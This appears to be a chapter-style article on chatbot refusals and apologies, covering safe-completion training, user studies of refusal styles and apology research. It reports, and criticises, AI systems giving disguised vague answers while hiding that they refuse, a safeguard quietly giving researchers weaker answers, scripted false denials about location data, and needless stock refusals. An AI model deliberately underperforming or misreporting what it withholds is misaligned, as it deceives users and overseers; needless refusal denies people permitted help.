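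Without that information, the model may invent an explanation, as the chatbots in Erdal's conversations did. Such mistakes are harder to find and remove than a fixed line. The developer also has to decide which facts the model may reveal. A hidden instruction not to discuss location could turn an honest answer into a denial, which may be what happened at Snapchat.

Developers could keep external filters for serious risks and let the model handle most everyday questions about privacy, such as how the app knows someone's town. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable because it wanted protection that didn't depend on the model's own judgement, but these everyday questions don't need that protection. Letting the model answer them would leave fewer scripted replies that could be wrong.

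### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to reduce the need for stock refusals by changing how it trains its models. Its models used to learn to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The newer method judges whether the answer is safe instead of trying to guess the user's intent.

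The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless questions directly, gives only general guidance where details could be dangerous, and otherwise declines politely with a brief reason and some alternatives. It then practises, and two other models score each reply for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

With invented scores, OpenAI's formula gives a reward of 0 to a full answer that is very helpful but dangerous (h = 1, s = 0). A curt refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) earns 0.1, while a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something useful might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, and earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as the safety rules allow.

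When someone asked GPT-5 for technical details about setting off fireworks remotely, it declined and explained that the details could enable harm. It then recommended the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. An older model, o3, answered a question about the same subject with the stock sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. They tested one pair of models that differed only in their safety training, and a second pair, o3 and GPT-5. Models trained with the newer method gave safer replies to questions that could have either harmless or harmful uses, made less serious mistakes, and were more helpful overall.

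Both AI systems and human reviewers graded the replies, but Yuan and colleagues report no measure of users' trust. Better answers and fewer stock refusals should give users fewer reasons to doubt the system. But the safety score measures whether a reply follows the content policy, so a harmless but false statement about what data the assistant can access could still count as safe. Retraining is also much slower than editing a message, and only a company that trains its own model can do it.

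*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards explaining its refusals and suggesting constructive alternatives while still refusing. Users would then know that the model was holding something back.

### The refusal that people like best

*Let Them Down Easy!* examined which refusals people prefer. In the study, 480 people in the United States rated a total of 3,840 replies. Each participant sent two requests to each of four chatbots, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive. The researchers assigned the motives. For example, a participant might request classic jokes for a light-hearted book or for material to adapt to offend people.

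GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

- a direct refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- partial compliance, which gave general information without useful details
- a full answer

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales such as helpfulness, transparency, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. They liked full answers best and direct refusals least. Partial compliance came second, with less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal. Explanations came third, slightly ahead of offers of related information, particularly on transparency.

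Partial compliance, as defined in the study, is a problem because the reply "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague" and never states that it is a refusal. Fable's hidden safeguard did something similar on a larger scale by giving researchers weaker answers without telling them. The study's participants read each reply once and had little chance to find out that it was vague on purpose, but Fable's critics had read about the policy in Anthropic's document.

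People may therefore prefer a disguised refusal until they discover the disguise. Nobody has tested this by telling participants afterwards what the chatbot had withheld, but the research on apparent lies suggests that trust would fall sharply. A vague reply would work especially badly for the Ludlow user. They already know the assistant has their town, so general remarks about how apps find nearby walks would look evasive.

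Developers can keep the useful part of partial compliance without hiding that something was left out. The model can give whatever general information is safe, then say plainly that it has omitted the details. GPT-5's reply about fireworks is close to this. Users might rate such a reply lower in a survey than one that hides the omission, because they can see that they haven't received everything, but they would have less to discover later.

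User satisfaction is an imperfect guide to designing safety layers. Study participants reacted more negatively when a chatbot correctly refused a malicious request than when it wrongly refused a harmless one. They were playing assigned roles in single exchanges, and the researchers couldn't confirm that everyone stayed in character. Still, a developer who only maximised satisfaction would help people with harmful requests.

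The models that companies use to guide training rate refusals differently from users. Researchers tested six of these models, which often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. Several gave direct refusals their highest score when the user's motive was malicious. This may partly explain why the nine chatbots the researchers examined seldom used partial compliance. It also means developers who want a more open version of partial compliance will probably have to train for it deliberately.

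### After the error

Some scripted errors will reach users however carefully developers check their messages. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of chatbot apology for a mistake. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added how the mistake had happened, and an empathic one acknowledged its effect on the user. The researchers compare rote apologies to the fully scripted recording that callers hear while on hold.

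The 162 participants read about a woman called Alice who caught a chatbot in three mistakes. It gave the wrong time for a booking, cited an article that didn't exist, and suggested nursing or teaching as careers for her, apparently because of her sex. For each mistake, participants saw pairs of apologies and chose the one they preferred. The chatbot corrected itself the same way whichever apology it gave.

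| Mistake | Order of preference | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both others |

People preferred explanatory apologies overall, and they mentioned the explanation itself in about half the reasons they gave for choosing them. But some who rejected them thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame, and others said the explanation made it less credible. Some people preferred rote apologies, mostly because they were short. People who enjoyed chatting casually with chatbots were more likely to prefer empathic apologies.

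The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether it restored their trust. Every version came with a correct answer, and nobody saw a correction without an apology, so the correction may have mattered more than the apology. But participants said whether they would trust the chatbot to be right next time. They were more willing to trust it after the wrong booking time than after the invented article or the biased advice, so the kind of mistake may limit what any apology can achieve.

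The location line is most like the wrong booking time, because the user can immediately confirm the correction. The app could send a correction outside the conversation, such as, "Sorry, our earlier message was wrong. The assistant did have your town, and we had failed to update an automatic message. You can turn off location sharing in Settings." This corrects the false statement, explains its cause and gives the user something they can do.

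With this wording, the company also accepts responsibility. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research on robots in which admitting an internal fault preserved trust better than blaming someone else. Users see a filter as part of the product, so "our automatic message was out of date" is an admission, while "a third-party filter made an error" sounds more like an excuse. Either statement is useful only if it is true, so the company needs a record of which component produced the line.

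The timing is harder to get right. If the user has already noticed the contradiction, a correction confirms what they suspected and explains it. If they haven't, it draws their attention to an error that hadn't reduced their trust, although they may still want to know that the app shares their town. The company should send the correction only to people for whom the line was false. Otherwise, someone who had never shared their location would receive an apology for a true statement, and that apology would be a new scripted error.
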